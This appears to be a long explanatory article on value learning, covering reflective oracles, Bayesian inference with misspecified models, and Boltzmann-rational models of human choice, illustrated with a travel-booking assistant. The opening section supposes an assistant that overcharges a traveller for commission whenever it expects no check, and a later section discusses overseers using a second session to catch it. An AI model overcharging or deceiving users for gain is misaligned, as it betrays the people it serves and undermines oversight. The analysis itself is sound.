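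An overseer and a value learner are supposed to share a goal, and players with a shared goal can sometimes predict each other perfectly. For example, two players who both want their coins to match can settle on heads. The pessimistic results become relevant when the overseer has reason to distrust the AI. Suppose the assistant earns a commission on overpriced tickets. It gains by overcharging only when the traveller doesn't check the price, and the traveller wants to check only when the assistant overcharges. This has the structure of matching pennies, so the traveller is better off being unpredictable.

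### Reflective oracles

For more than twenty years, the only known sets with a grain of truth were small ones like the prisoner's dilemma example. Leike and colleagues found a very large one in 2016. It contains every strategy a computer program can carry out, as well as the best replies of Bayesian players who consider the whole set.

The construction gives all players access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

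The freedom to answer at random resolves the case of the contrary traveller. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would output 1, so both answers would be false. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and this is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random.

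Players with an oracle can predict each other without simulating each other. Alice asks whether Bob will turn left with probability above one half, then, depending on the answer, above one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten answers narrow the probability to a range about one thousandth wide. She can also use the oracle to compare her own options. When two options are exactly equally good, the oracle answers at random, so she chooses at random. This is how players who only choose their best option can reach an equilibrium that requires chance.

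Neither impossibility result applies to this construction. Wyeth and colleagues explain that it violates Nachbar's requirement about deterministic strategies because some random strategies in the set have no deterministic counterpart in it. Foster and Young's argument relies on payoffs that vary by arbitrary real numbers, which the set excludes, and the oracle can shift the players' estimates enough to make two options exactly equal.

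If the players have to learn what game they are in, a Bayesian player may again be too cautious to experiment. Leike and colleagues describe a player of matching pennies who wins only a third of the rounds but keeps showing heads, because its prior makes it almost certain that any deviation would end all reward forever. They avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts on it for a while and then draws again. The random draws make the players explore enough to approach equilibrium.

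In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues gave the first full proof that Bayesian players with a shared oracle satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in any computable repeated game. If the players use Thompson sampling, they don't need to know at the start that other players exist. The paper also covers an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them.

No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. A program can produce guesses that converge to the answers of a suitable oracle, but no one can ever tell how close the current guess is. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles and the solution works only if all agents use the same one, which amounts to centrally coordinating their designs.

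The choice matters when, for example, Alice and Bob are walking towards each other and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. "Both keep left" and "both keep right" are each consistent. If Alice's oracle gives the first answer and Bob's gives the second, each predicts the other wrongly, although neither oracle breaks any rule. Wyeth and colleagues agree that a shared oracle is hard to justify for humans, but suggest it might be reasonable for people who share a culture.

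The objection is weaker than it looks for a value learner, because the set includes every computable strategy, whichever oracle the AI uses. A person whose behaviour some program could reproduce is therefore in the set, even without an oracle. The AI could then learn to predict that person, but it would still need an oracle that nobody can build.

### Whether a larger AI escapes the regress

The theorems about games assume that all players have the same powers, so the case of a very large AI and an ordinary person needs a separate argument. A traveller's model of the AI is part of the traveller's thinking. An AI with enough computing power to simulate the whole traveller would therefore simulate that model too, with no extra computation. If the traveller thinks "it will push the cheap fare, because I took it last time", that one sentence is the whole model of the AI, and the regress of each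 modelling the other ends there.

Even when a human overseer's behaviour depends on the AI's own, a much larger AI can model the overseer exactly, provided that the overseer's model of the AI is much simpler than the AI itself. Since two agents cannot both have perfect models of each other, an overseer whom the AI models exactly cannot fully foresee the AI's choices.

Making the AI larger does not make a contrary person's response to its announcement any more predictable. It also does not solve a problem with very suggestible people. If a traveller always books whichever of two trains the assistant names, either forecast would come true, so the assistant decides the outcome by choosing which to announce. It could predict every booking correctly and learn nothing about which train the traveller would have preferred.

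The regress can return when the human uses AI tools. Suppose the traveller opens a second session with the same assistant, asks what the first session will recommend, and decides based on the answer. To predict the traveller, the first session has to predict the second, which has to predict the first. More computing power does not help, because the copy is always as large as the original. If the answers are random, a consistent forecast may exist, as it did for the contrary traveller, but it may be no better than one half.

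There is no regress if the first session is given the second one's answer before predicting the traveller. But an overseer who uses such a tool to catch the AI misbehaving has good reason to keep the answer hidden.

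## What a Bayesian learner concludes when every hypothesis is wrong

Bayes' rule works the same way whether or not the truth is in the hypothesis class. The probabilities always add up to one, so if every description of the traveller is wrong, the wrong descriptions share all the probability. Statisticians have known since the 1960s that, as data accumulate, nearly all of it usually goes to the description whose predictions are closest to the true distribution of the data, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

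### The nearest wrong hypothesis

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data that come from another. If p(x) is the true probability of outcome x and q(x) is the probability under the hypothesis, the divergence is a sum over all outcomes:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

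Take again the traveller who cares about speed but books whatever the website lists first, and suppose the direct train is listed first for 80% of trips. "Comfort first" predicts a direct booking 90% of the time, so its divergence from the truth is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04 nats. "Speed first" predicts a direct booking 20% of the time, so its divergence is about 0.83 nats. If the assistant starts with even odds and sees eight direct bookings out of ten, its odds become about 2,600 to 1 in favour of "comfort first". The assistant favours the wrong values, even though its hypothesis class contained the right ones, because the class paired them with a wrong account of how the traveller books.

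When observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, each one changes the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses by, on average, the difference between their divergences from the truth. Hypotheses further from the truth therefore lose probability exponentially fast relative to nearer ones. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the learner's probability concentrates on the hypotheses nearest the truth. If several are equally near, the learner may never settle on one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to classes of hypotheses too rich to describe with a finite list of numbers, and worked out how fast the learner converges. Maximum likelihood, which picks the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, leads to the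 same nearest hypothesis. Halbert White analysed that case in 1982.

The nearest hypothesis can still be right about what matters. In one of Kleijn and van der Vaart's examples, a learner fits a curve to noisy data and wrongly assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. Given enough data, it still learns the correct curve. In the traveller example, the forecasts were roughly right but the values were wrong. KL divergence measures only how well a hypothesis predicts the observations, so we can't tell from a small divergence whether the hypothesis is right about what matters.

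### Two coins that break the assumptions

People's choices are seldom independent of one another. Suppose a learner watches a coin and assumes that the tosses are independent and that every value of the coin's fixed bias is equally likely. After h heads in N tosses, by Laplace's rule of succession, it assigns probability (h + 1)/(N + 2) to heads on the next toss.

If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles on one half. No other fixed bias would do better, but anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every toss. An assistant that ignores the time of day would make the same mistake about a commuter who always takes the fast train in the morning and the direct train home. It would conclude that the commuter is equally likely to take either train, which under the usual human model means indifference, even though the commuter has a firm preference for each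 trip.

Now suppose the coin produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling the length of the run each time. The first 31 tosses include 21 heads, so the forecast for heads is 22/33, or two thirds. The next 32 tosses are all tails. The forecast falls to one half after 11 of them and to 34% by the end of the run, and then the next 64 tosses are all heads. The forecast is on the wrong side of one half for about the first third of every run, so the stretches of error double in length along with the runs. The proportion of heads never settles, so there is no nearest bias for the learner to converge on.

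*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates a further problem for a learner that also acts. In its example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which is always worse. The agent considers only worlds in which each observation is random and depends on nothing but the latest action. Suppose it takes the worse action as long as the observations alternate perfectly, then switches permanently to the better one. In every world it considers, chance soon breaks the alternation, so this policy performs almost perfectly. But if the observations really do alternate forever, the agent never stops taking the worse action.

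Adding the alternating world to the class doesn't help much, because some other regular pattern that the class leaves out could trigger a similar rule. The post concedes that an agent with exactly this flaw seems contrived. But the example shows that doing well on every hypothesis in a class doesn't guarantee doing reasonably well outside it.

### Nearly certain of a wrong answer

Suppose the traveller wants to avoid crowded trains, but the assistant considers only "comfort first" and "speed first". Both are wrong, but "comfort first" predicts the bookings slightly better, by an average of 0.01 nats per booking. After 1,000 bookings the gap has grown to 10 nats, which typically puts the odds at e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. After 2,000 bookings they are nearly 500 million to 1. The odds only compare the two hypotheses with each other, so the assistant would need a separate check to detect that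 both fit badly.

More data reduces the effect of a bad prior, provided the prior doesn't rule out the truth. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts this with the effect of a wrong model, which more data generally cannot reduce.

The figure of 22,000 to 1 is only typical, because luck can move the odds a long way in either direction. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied a fair coin and a learner with two hypotheses, that heads come up 40% or 60% of the time. The hypotheses are equally wrong, but the learner's odds can still move far from even. Each head in excess of the number of tails multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, so an ordinary excess of 30 in 1,000 tosses gives odds of about 190,000 to 1. Only 27% of samples of that size leave the learner's probability between 1% and 99%. With a million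 tosses, fewer than 1% do. In the rest, the learner is almost certain of a bias towards heads half the time and of a bias towards tails the other half.

If one hypothesis is nearer the truth, the learner eventually settles on it, but it can become confident long before it becomes reliable. When Yang and Zhu changed the 40% hypothesis to 42%, the worse hypothesis still got a probability above 99% in 14.8% of samples of 1,000 tosses. That rate stays above 1% for every sample size from 36 tosses to 11,611. This false confidence arises when the hypotheses err in opposite directions, as "comfort first" and "speed first" might. If the two hypotheses are 40% and 42%, which err in the same direction, the learner settles on the better one without such reversals.

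Yang and Zhu tried to explain a puzzle in biology, where Bayesian methods routinely assign probabilities near 100% to evolutionary trees, even when different analyses support conflicting trees. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich and colleagues, 2020) documented the same pattern in prominent studies in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where nearly all the probability went to one model although other measures of fit showed no large differences.

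Learners that estimate a continuous quantity can also be overconfident. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that a misspecified learner's margins of error can be too wide or too narrow, in some cases extremely so. Suppose the assistant is estimating how many minutes the traveller likes to allow for a connection. It assumes that the traveller's choices have a standard deviation of one minute, when the real figure is three. Its estimate converges to the right average, but its 95% intervals are a third as wide as they should be and contain that average only about 49% of the time, however many trips it sees.

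### Giving the data less weight

In these examples the learner eventually finds the nearest hypothesis, if there is one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that a learner can fail to do so for a long time, even on an ordinary curve-fitting problem. The true curve was a flat line. The learner could choose among polynomials of degree 0 to 50, so the flat line was available, but it wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. About half the data points had no noise and sat at a single spot on the line, while the rest were noisy. After 100 points, the learner favoured complicated curves that predicted badly, even though the noiseless points should have made the problem easier. The same method worked very well when the noise was equal everywhere.

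Grünwald and van Ommen reported more of the experiments in a longer 2014 version of the paper. In one, the learner had 50 possible explanatory variables, of which only four mattered. With up to about 100 observations, its squared error was about three times the lowest achievable, and it underestimated its own error. It recovered with much more data, but recovery took even longer with 100 possible variables.

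This happens because a Bayesian learner's averaged forecast can beat the best single hypothesis, even if the hypotheses in the average are bad. With the fair coin, an equal mixture of 40% and 60% gives exactly the right forecast. In the curve-fitting problem, a mixture of complicated curves could represent the low noise at the one spot, which no single curve in the class could do. Bayes' rule favors good probability forecasts, so the learner kept the mixture even though nearly every curve in it was far from the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification benign if no mixture of the hypotheses is closer to the truth than the best single one, and bad if some mixture is. Bad misspecification is a particular problem for a value learner, which needs the values inside the individual hypotheses and can't rely on the averaged forecast alone.

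Their repair is to give the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r)^η × P(r)

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. With η = 0.4, roughly the value their method chose in the flat-line problem, 100 observations count as 40.

The method, SafeBayes, tries several values of η. For each, it goes through the data in order and predicts every observation from the ones before it. It scores these predictions by how well a single hypothesis, picked at random according to its current probability, would do on average. Scoring the averaged forecast instead, as a Bayesian would, tends to select an η close to 1, which doesn't fix the problem because the averaged forecast was already good.

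SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and at most slightly worse when it was right. A small η does slow learning. Grünwald and van Ommen stress that their evidence is experimental and doesn't prove that the failure would last forever in an unlimited class, although Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved this for a more artificial problem. The effect also shrinks in less extreme set-ups. It still matters in practice, because SafeBayes has also substantially outperformed standard Bayes on several real data sets.

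For the traveller who avoids crowds, a weight of 0.1 would reduce the odds after 1,000 bookings from 22,000 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. After 10,000 bookings, the odds would again be 22,000 to 1, still in favour of "comfort first". A fixed weight delays the unwarranted confidence, but it does not change which hypothesis is nearest or make that hypothesis right about values.

Jewson reviews the many other ways statisticians have since proposed to choose the weight. Some are meant to give margins of error the right width. In the example of the connection times, a weight of one ninth would do this exactly, but when a model has several unknown quantities, no single weight is generally right for all of them. A comment on *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), a blog post about the paper of that name, recommends a different method, BayesBag, which repeats the analysis on many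 resampled copies of the data and averages the results. Different resamples of a fair coin's tosses would often favour different hypotheses, so the average would be less extreme.

The logarithmic score makes a learner very sensitive to rare surprises, so other methods replace it. A hypothesis that gives some booking a probability of one in a million loses 13.8 nats when that booking happens. This is more than "comfort first" gained over 1,000 bookings, so one mistaken click could reverse the assistant's conclusion. Scores that limit the loss from a single observation avoid this. But Jewson points out that when the model is wrong, different scores lead the learner to different answers from the same data, so choosing a score means choosing which errors matter. For a value learner, the important errors are errors about values, which no score computed from observed choices measures directly.

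### Good forecasts with the wrong values behind them

Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains why this is a problem for value learning in particular. Values are latent variables, which appear in the model but never in the data. Under some technical conditions, fitting a correct model to enough choices gives the right answer for the latent variables. If the model is wrong, the variable it labels "the utility function" may not represent what the person wants, even after the model is fitted to many choices.

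Steinhardt's first illustration is a straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose the traveller's annoyance at waiting equals the square of the wait in hours, but the assistant assumes the relationship is linear. If it sees only waits under an hour, the best line rises by one point per hour. If it sees only waits between two and three hours, the best line rises by five. Each line fits its own data fairly well, and more data of the same kind would only make the assistant surer of the slope. But there is no true slope, and the one it learns depends on which waits it happened to see. The line from the short waits would predict about 3 points of annoyance for a three-hour wait, when the real figure is 9.

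A model can infer a person's preferences wrongly even when those preferences are definite. In Steinhardt's example, a shopper likes cold drinks on warm days, but the model has no record of the temperature. Suppose half the days are warm, and the shopper chooses the cold drink 90% of the time on warm days and 10% of the time on cool ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates put the cold drink 2.2 points ahead on warm days and 2.2 behind on cool days, but without the temperature, the fitted difference is zero. The model predicts a year's sales correctly but describes a shopper who doesn't care, when in fact the shopper has a strong preference every day. If the shop also charges more for cold drinks in summer, the model could make a worse mistake and infer that the shopper likes high prices. It would then give bad advice about raising them.

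Steinhardt suggests judging an inferred value by whether it gives good predictions in many different situations, including hypothetical ones, and not only in situations like those in the data. To pass this test, a utility function would have to be right about everything that could ever show up in a choice. Steinhardt admits it is unclear how to train a system this way, since most of the hypothetical situations never occur and so provide no data.

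One commenter on the post thinks the difficulty is overstated, because an AI capable of scientific research would stop fitting a straight line to an obvious curve and try other kinds of curve until one appeared to fit. That is a fair reply to the first illustration, at least if the waits vary enough for the bend to show. It works less well for the drinks example, because the sales records may not look wrong. If the weather changes irregularly from day to day, the shopper's choices look like coin tosses, and a model of an indifferent shopper fits them very well.

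## Boltzmann rationality: the standard model of human choice and its fit to real people

Boltzmann rationality, the usual human model in value learning, comes down to one formula. If an action a is worth Q(a) to a person, the person takes it with probability

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

The sum runs over every action b the person could take, and researchers often shorten the formula to P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a)). Q(a) includes the immediate reward from action a and the discounted rewards it makes possible later. The parameter β ≥ 0 sets how reliably the person picks the better option.

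Suppose the direct train is worth 1 point to a traveller, the faster train is worth 0, and β is 2. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the traveller books the direct train with probability 7.39/8.39, or 88%, and the faster one with probability 12%. With β = 0 the traveller picks at random. With β = 5 the probability of booking the direct train is 99.3%, and it approaches 100% as β grows further.

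The formula predicts that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. With β = 2, a person chooses the worse of two options 45% of the time if it is worse by 0.1 points, but only 0.25% of the time if it is worse by 3. These probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value, so the 88% would fit equally well if the trains differed by 2 points and β were 1. For this reason, many researchers fix β at 1 and scale the rewards instead.

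### From an axiom in psychology to inverse reinforcement learning

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom: the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available. Under this axiom, someone who books the direct train four times as often as the faster one would keep to that ratio after the website adds a coach. It follows that every option has a fixed positive weight and that people choose each option with probability proportional to its weight. When the weight is the exponential of a reward, psychologists call this the Luce–Shepard rule, and roboticists call it the Boltzmann model if the options are movements. Boltzmann's name comes from physics, where the same expression gives the probability that a system at a given temperature is in a state with a given energy. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) traces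 the robotics formula back to Luce's axiom.

The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula from different assumptions in the early 1970s. He assumed that people always choose the option that is best for them, but that the researcher can't see everything that makes it best. If the hidden parts of the options' values are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the researcher will observe exactly the probabilities in the formula.

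Both explanations predict that 12% of bookings go to the faster train, but they have different consequences for a value learner. If the randomness is in the traveller, those bookings are slips, and a helpful assistant should query them. If the randomness is only in what the assistant can't see, the traveller had a good reason each time, perhaps an early meeting, and the assistant should leave the bookings alone.

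Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced the formula to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007, using it as the human model in a Bayesian version of the method. A year later Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied an exponential rule to whole courses of action and used it to infer taxi drivers' route preferences from GPS records. They argued that many probability distributions match the average features of the observed routes, such as length and number of turns, and that the learner should pick the one that assumes the least beyond those averages. This is the distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness, and it makes each route's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

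Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, also handles chance events that the person cannot foresee. It describes someone who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their behaviour random. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists it with Boltzmann rationality and perfect choice as the three models of human behaviour behind most work in the field.

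Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy differ in what they assume about the person's future choices. Under Boltzmann rationality, Q(a) is the value of an action if the person chooses perfectly from then on, which is a little odd for someone who is choosing imperfectly now. Under maximum causal entropy, the person goes on choosing randomly and gains from having several good options. Suppose a traveller can take a direct train or go to a hub with three onward trains, and all four journeys are worth 1 point. Boltzmann rationality gives the hub a probability of 50%. With a comparable amount of noise, maximum causal entropy gives it 75%, because each complete journey gets a quarter.

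The Bradley–Terry rule is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β folded into the scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it by assuming logistic noise in the difference between two answers' scores. The difference between two of McFadden's Gumbel terms also has a logistic distribution. A rater who compares finished answers has no further actions to plan, so the rule doesn't need to account for the future.

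| Human model | What the person chooses between | What goes into the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Actions available now | Value of the action if every later choice is perfect |
| Maximum causal entropy | Actions available now | Value of the action if later choices are also random, with a bonus for randomness |
| Bradley–Terry | Two finished items, such as answers | Score of each item |

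Researchers use the term "Boltzmann rationality" loosely. Dragan treats Bradley–Terry, Luce–Shepard and Boltzmann as names for one model, and several papers that test Boltzmann rationality on people use the version that scores whole courses of action.

### Why it became the default

An assistant that assumes people always choose perfectly cannot recover from a single mistake. Suppose a traveller who prefers the direct train books the faster one by accident. The true hypothesis gave that booking a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule eliminates that hypothesis. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 2, the same accident shifts the odds by a factor of 7.4 towards a hypothesis with the opposite one-point preference, and two ordinary bookings more than reverse that shift.

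The formula also makes some choices more informative than others. The assistant learns almost nothing from the booking if the two trains are almost equally good under every hypothesis. But a hypothesis loses nearly all its probability if it implies that the traveller has just made a three-point mistake.

The model is also convenient. The logarithm of the odds between two options is β times the difference in their values. So for one-off choices between options whose value is a weighted sum of features such as price and duration, the best-fitting weights are easy to find, because a computer search cannot get stuck at a second-best answer.

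The Boltzmann model also needs little data. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) compares it with imitation learning, which trains a model to copy people's recorded actions. Imitation learning needs many recordings from the setting where it will be used, and may not carry over to another. A Boltzmann model needs only a reward function, and it can predict behaviour in a new setting as long as people there act nearly optimally. Robots have used such models to guess which object a person is reaching for and to help them reach it. Bobu and colleagues list successes in inferring what people want and predicting what they will do, with mobile robots, self-driving cars and robot arms.

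The formula also makes testable predictions about people. Adding an option should not change the relative probabilities of choosing the others, a mistake in one choice should not predict mistakes in later ones, and an option's value should not depend on which other options are available.

### Red bus, blue bus

Economists usually illustrate the problem with Luce's axiom with an example about two buses. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and does each half the time. Then a blue bus is added that is identical except for its colour. We would expect the commuter to still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. But the axiom keeps the ratio of driving to taking the red bus at one to one, and the blue bus is just as good as the red, so the formula predicts that the commuter will choose each option a third of the time.

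The same error occurs when a learner infers values from behaviour. Suppose the commuter drives 50% of the time and takes each bus 25% of the time. With β fixed at 1, the learner must infer that driving is worth ln 2, or about 0.69 points, more than either bus, although the commuter is indifferent.

Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and economists have since developed versions of the formula that group similar options together. For most sets of options the grouping is easy enough, because someone can see that two buses are the same. Bobu and colleagues point out that movements are harder to group. A person can walk around a table along infinitely many slightly different paths, so almost every option has near-duplicates, and some have many more than others.

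They tested this with 80 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded three who failed an attention check. Participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw two equally short paths, one to the left of the obstacle and one to the right, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same two paths plus two more on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicts from the first group's choices that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did.

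Their model, LESS, divides each path's Boltzmann weight by a measure of how many paths are similar to it. Three similar paths on the right then count as roughly one, and the prediction stays at 47.5%. With 37 people, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the result is compatible with LESS and hard to reconcile with the plain Boltzmann formula. Neither model explains why people favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the other two.

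In simulations, the density of similar options also distorted what a Boltzmann learner inferred. The learner inferred too little from a demonstration with many near-duplicates, because they counted as other good ways to do the task, and too much from a demonstration with few. Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. A computer can't list every possible movement, so both LESS and the Boltzmann formula rely on a sample. In the laptop task, when samples held 100 movements or fewer, inferences from a single demonstration varied less between samples under LESS. When the learner pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann formula gave more consistent answers. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so the robot experiment doesn't settle which method infers values more accurately.

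### The same mistake every morning

Laidlaw and Dragan describe a person who can walk to work by several routes. The person wants to take the shortest route, B, but takes route A four days in a row. Anyone watching would expect route A on the fifth day. The Boltzmann model still predicts route B, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones once the goal is known.

With a gap of one point and β = 2, the formula gives a 12% chance of the worse route on any one day, so four in a row should happen about once in 5,000 tries. People often take the worse route repeatedly, out of habit, muscle memory or never having looked at a map. A learner that isn't given the person's goal will assign a much higher probability to the person liking route A than to four mistakes in a row.

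Their alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the exponential rule to whole policies. A person settles on a way of behaving with probability proportional to exp(βJ), where J is its average total reward, and then sticks to it. Suppose the walker chose a habit once, with an 88% chance of choosing the better route. The chance of four days on route A would then be 12% instead of one in 5,000, and the fifth day's route would be easy to predict.

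They compared the two models on recordings of pairs of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game about making soup together in a cramped kitchen. The aim of the game is known, so the test isolates the link from values to behaviour. The models predicted each player's next action in games of about three minutes, played in three different kitchens. The Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any kitchen, and neither did a model of a perfect player. The policy version did nearly as well as an imitation model trained on other people's games.

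The result overstates how badly the Boltzmann formula performs. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", where the player did nothing, so a model can score well just by predicting inaction. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed those moments, the Boltzmann model predicted better, though still not as well as the other two. They also set β at 10 because noisier simulated players earned almost no points, rather than choosing the β that fitted people best. The result is stronger evidence that mistakes are not independent than that the formula is useless, and the policy version itself keeps the exponential rule and assumes that people are close to optimal.

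*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) provides further evidence from more than 500,000 simulated agents. In adversarial imitation learning, one network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, while the agent learns to fool it. Two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, had demonstrations from both a person and a trained agent, and the best settings differed between the two sources. For most tasks with artificial demonstrations, it helped to show the judging network the demonstrator's actions as well as the resulting positions, but with human demonstrations it was better to leave the actions out. The judging network also picked up the quirks of human demonstrations more easily.

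Orsini and colleagues suggest some reasons. People pause to think, so in many situations the most probable action is to do nothing, and what a person does next may depend on more than the present situation. Skalse and Abate cite the study as showing that human data differ observably from data generated from the standard assumptions. The study supports that claim only indirectly, because the artificial demonstrations came from agents trained to do well, not from a Boltzmann model fitted to the human demonstrators. The people could also end a demonstration when they thought they had finished, which the imitating agent could not do, and Orsini and colleagues warn against generalizing from two tasks.

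### What people weigh when they compare

The Boltzmann formula doesn't specify which values people compare, so a model of human choice can use the right formula with the wrong values. To model how people choose the better of two short clips of behaviour, most researchers have put each clip's total reward, called its partial return, into the exponent. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes this as the dominant model.

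Scoring clips by partial return gives strange results when a clip ends at the wrong moment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward during the clip, so the car that is about to crash has the higher partial return.

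They propose that people judge clips by regret, the amount by which the driver fell short of the best possible driving:

regret = value at the start − (reward during the clip + value at the end)

The value of a situation here is the total reward still to come if the driver does everything right. Suppose a crash loses 50 points and a scrape loses 1. The first car starts safe, with a value of 0, and ends with a value of −50 before losing any points, so its regret is 50. The second starts at −1, because a scrape is the best possible outcome, and ends at 0 after losing that point, so its regret is 0. With β = 1, partial return predicts that 73% of people would prefer the first clip, while regret predicts that almost everyone would prefer the second.

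To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Most moves cost a little money, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. After removing people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 judgments from 50 participants. They scored each model by its average logarithmic loss on judgments they had not used to fit it, where lower is better. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, compared with 0.69 for giving each option a 50% probability.

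The regret model fits better, but both models predict the judgments only modestly well. A model that gave every actual judgment a probability of 57% would have a loss of 0.57, and one that gave each a probability of 54% would have a loss of 0.62. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because participants could also answer that two clips were equally good, and neither model allows for that answer.

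The experiment also suggests that a rough model of human choice can sometimes be good enough. Knox and colleagues inferred reward functions from the judgments and checked how well a simulated van did when it acted on them. The regret model led to nearly optimal deliveries more often when there were few judgments, but with about 180 or more, both models always did, even though the partial-return model described the participants' judgments less well. However, the game had only a few things to care about, and the researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those clips, that model led to deliveries worse than random driving.

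### When one score is not enough

For language models, the fit depends on whether a single score per answer can account for people's comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each pair's scores differ by one point, and people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. Other models with one score per answer and independent noise give slightly different numbers, but all of them require people to prefer A to C at least 73% of the time, a condition statisticians call strong stochastic transitivity.

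*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses the condition to test the whole family at once. It reports significant violations for every combination of language model and dataset, and neither random noise nor known biases such as the order of the answers explains them. It tests the preferences of language models, not people, but these matter for training because developers now often have a language model compare answers in a person's place, then fit the usual single score to its choices.

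The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) names two ways in which the Boltzmann rule fails for human raters. First, a rater's preferences can be circular. They may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if, for instance, accuracy decides the first comparison, tone the second and length the third. Second, raters differ from one another, and the review cites a result that comparisons between pairs of answers cannot reveal which types of rater there are. Identifying the types would require people to rank at least three answers at a time.

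Differences between raters can make their combined preferences circular even if each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of the raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, just as it would if the raters had no preferences.

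Even a good fit would not make the scores dependable. Websites that rank chatbots by public vote also use Bradley–Terry, and *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) tests whether the order changes when a small fraction of the votes, such as 1%, is removed. It finds that the top places can change. The problem comes from close scores and influential votes, and it would arise even if every voter followed the formula.

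### How far a simple rule gets

The formula fits human choices better in the largest studies than in experiments designed to expose its flaws. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than thirty times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They fitted a series of models, from simple to almost unconstrained, and tested each on pairs that had not been used to fit it.

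One of the simplest models was the Boltzmann formula with the expected utility of each gamble in the exponent. A neural network learned how much utility people attach to each sum of money. This model picked the gamble that most participants preferred in 81.4% of problems. Accuracy rose to 82.3% when the model also allowed for people misjudging probabilities, as they do in prospect theory. A network that could use all the information about both gambles without restriction reached 84.8%. Guessing gives 50%, so the simple model achieved about nine tenths of the unrestricted network's improvement over guessing.

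That measure is lenient because a model gets full credit for predicting the majority's choice, even if its estimate of the majority's size is far off. Peterson and colleagues mainly compared squared errors in the predicted proportions, which fell most when they let the value of a gamble depend on the other gamble in the pair. A Boltzmann chooser values each option separately, which people do not seem to do. The simpler theories did especially badly on pairs in which one gamble was better in every outcome, and on pairs that offered a choice between a likely loss and high uncertainty. The study provides less evidence about the exponential itself, since most of the rival models kept it and changed only the expression inside it.

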